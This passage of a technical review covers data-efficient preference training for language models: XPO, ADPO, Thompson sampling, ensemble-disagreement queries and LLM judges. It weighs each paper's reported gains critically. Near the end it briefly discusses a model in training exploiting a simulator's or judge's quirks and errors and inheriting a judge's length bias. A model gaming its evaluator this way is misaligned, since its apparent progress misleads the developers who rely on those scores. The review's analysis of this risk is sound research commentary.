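rounds. At $\beta = 0.02$ that is about 260 rounds, and at $\beta = 0.01$ about 134,000. The proof only covers values of $\beta$ below 0.087. Guo and colleagues used 0.1, so it doesn't mean that their kind of training fails. It matters more for someone who sets a low penalty because they want the model to discover things it would hardly ever write.

Their remedy, XPO, samples one answer from the current model and the other, $\tilde\tau$, from the starting model, and adds a term to the loss:

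$$\min_\pi\;\; \alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde\tau_i) + \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The new bonus term lowers the probability of answers that the starting model tends to give, which makes other answers more likely. If the starting model writes answer A 99.9% of the time and answer B 0.1% of the time, passive sampling takes about 1,000 attempts to produce B once. The bonus lowers the probability of A until B appears and the judge can compare the two. If A wins, the DPO term raises its probability again. The policy is optimistic in the same sense as UBP2's planner, because it acts as if untested answers might be good.

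XPO's guarantee no longer depends exponentially on $1/\beta$, but the number of comparisons it needs still grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Li and Yan's worst-case analysis also applies to optimistic methods like XPO.

In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts per round and labels from a preference model of similar size. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, so XPO's lead could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues base their claim that XPO needs less data on the finding that it roughly matched a model whose training used four times as many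 generated answers.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Another approach is to keep the policy as it is and choose more carefully among its answers. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that some comparisons would barely change a model's answers, while others would greatly improve them.

Thompson sampling, the posterior sampling that DPS uses, can pick out useful comparisons. For each prompt, the program draws two plausible reward models at random, and the teacher compares the candidate answers that each model scores highest. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues used uncertainty about the reward model to guide exploration with language models. This significantly improved the reward model, but they kept the language model fixed.

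Thompson sampling asks only about answers that might be the best, which choosing by disagreement doesn't guarantee. Suppose two reward models score four answers as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Second reward model | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

The models disagree most about C and D, where one predicts a preference of 5% and the other 95%. But both rate A and B higher, so learning whether C or D is preferred would hardly affect what the language model should write. Thompson sampling would compare A with B whenever it drew both models.

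#### Skipping the easy pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, start from a fixed set of answer pairs and save labels by skipping some of them. Their method, ADPO, calculates the difference in reward between the two answers from the language model's own probabilities, as in DPO. If the difference is below a threshold $\Gamma$, ADPO collects the label. If it is larger, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction. (One equation in the paper mistakenly swaps these cases.) With $\Gamma = 1.5$, ADPO uses the model's prediction once the model is 82% confident, a much lower threshold than SURF's 99%.

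Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with 62,000 preference pairs, whose labels they describe as human. ADPO used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, while DPO used all the labels and averaged 58.7. They conclude that ADPO needs only about half as many labels as DPO.

The paper's results table weakens that conclusion. Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after about 36,000 labels, so stopping it there would have saved nearly as many labels as ADPO did. ADPO's lead over DPO with all the labels comes from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scored 45.5 against 41.9. On the other five, DPO was ahead by 0.3 points on average. With a threshold of 1.0 and only 16,000 labels, ADPO lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 27.9 before preference training to 20.4. The model's own labels do seem to raise the average score, since versions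 without them scored lower despite using more queries.

### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the largest measured saving in labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. According to them, earlier work achieved two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

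The method repeats the following steps:

1. The current model writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with 100 small networks attached predicts the preference for every possible pair. For each prompt, the program queries the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The labels update the reward model and the attached networks.
4. The language model trains on the answers it has just written, and on sixteen answers to each of 64 new prompts, using pairs that the reward model ranks far apart.

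In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second comparison can improve the reward model much. Because the 100 networks share the main model's features, together they add less than 5% to its parameters.

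Online training on random pairs also did much better than offline training, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the gain. It required one further change. If $p$ is the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, the language model's training signal for that answer is

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

Performance eventually collapsed with $\epsilon = 0$, which gives two equally good answers a signal of zero. A small positive $\epsilon$ makes both answers slightly more likely. This increase may counteract the loss of probability that Tang and colleagues observed in pairwise training, although Asghari and colleagues don't test that explanation.

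Online training used fewer labels without generating more text. With these settings, each query involves 32 generated answers, so 20,000 queries involve about 640,000. Offline training with 200,000 labels generates about 800,000 answers: two per label, and another two per prompt when it trains the policy.

#### Why disagreement worked this time

In the 2017 robot experiments, choosing queries by disagreement sometimes hurt performance. One likely cause was that some queries concerned behaviour the policy no longer produced. This doesn't happen with language models here, because all sixteen candidates come from the current policy and answer the same prompt. The reward model also starts with features from a pretrained language model and measures disagreement across 100 networks instead of three. No experiment separates these differences, so it is unclear which matters most.

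#### How far the result reaches

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated all of these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulator also decided the win rates, so if the language model had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, this would have counted as progress. However, the simulator was much larger than the model in training, and its answers were random on close pairs. Asghari and colleagues say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, so independent confirmation may take a while.

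They also predict that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. This prediction extrapolates from fitted curves, and the offline curve, which ends at 200,000 labels, would have to keep its shape for another factor of 5,000. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 online labels to a thousandfold at a million, the number of offline labels needed to match them would have to grow roughly as the number of online labels to the power of 2.2. The tenfold saving was measured, at least for this simulator, and seems a much safer basis for planning.

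### Replacing the expert with a judge

Using a model as the judge costs so little per query that there is less need to limit the number of queries. Guo and colleagues' results are good evidence that this can work, because people preferred the answers of a model trained on such a judge's feedback. A developer can also change what the judge looks for by rewriting its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and quality stayed above that of the starting model.

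That experiment also shows how directly a model picks up a judge's preferences. The preference for short answers was deliberate, but an unintended one would have the same effect. Suppose a judge rates longer answers 0.5 points higher than an expert would. Between two equally good answers, it then picks the longer one 62% of the time. A thousand labels measure that percentage with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and a million with one of 0.05, so with more labels from the same judge, the model only learns the bias more precisely. Averaging the judgments over both orders of the answers removes a preference for the first answer, but it requires a second evaluation and doesn't correct the length bias.

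Tang and colleagues measured the effect of training a language model too long against an imperfect preference model. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its win rate according to the 11-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell. The smaller preference model also became less accurate as the answers grew less like those in its training data. Larger language models showed the same pattern because the smaller preference model was what limited performance.

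This suggests using expert labels to keep the judge accurate. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models With Online Natural Language Feedback* does this for tasks where experts can review only a few answers. Its method trains a model against a language-model judge, stops when further training starts to exploit the judge's errors, collects new expert feedback on the model's current answers, and updates the judge. The paper tests this method on creative writing with Qwen3-8B and alignment research with Claude Haiku 4.5.

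Expert labels can also reveal which way a judge is biased. If an expert and the judge disagree on 100 pairs, and the judge chose the longer answer in 70 of them, a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance. An expert who agrees with the judge on 80% of pairs would have to label about 500 pairs to find those 100 disagreements, which would take roughly eight hours at a minute each.
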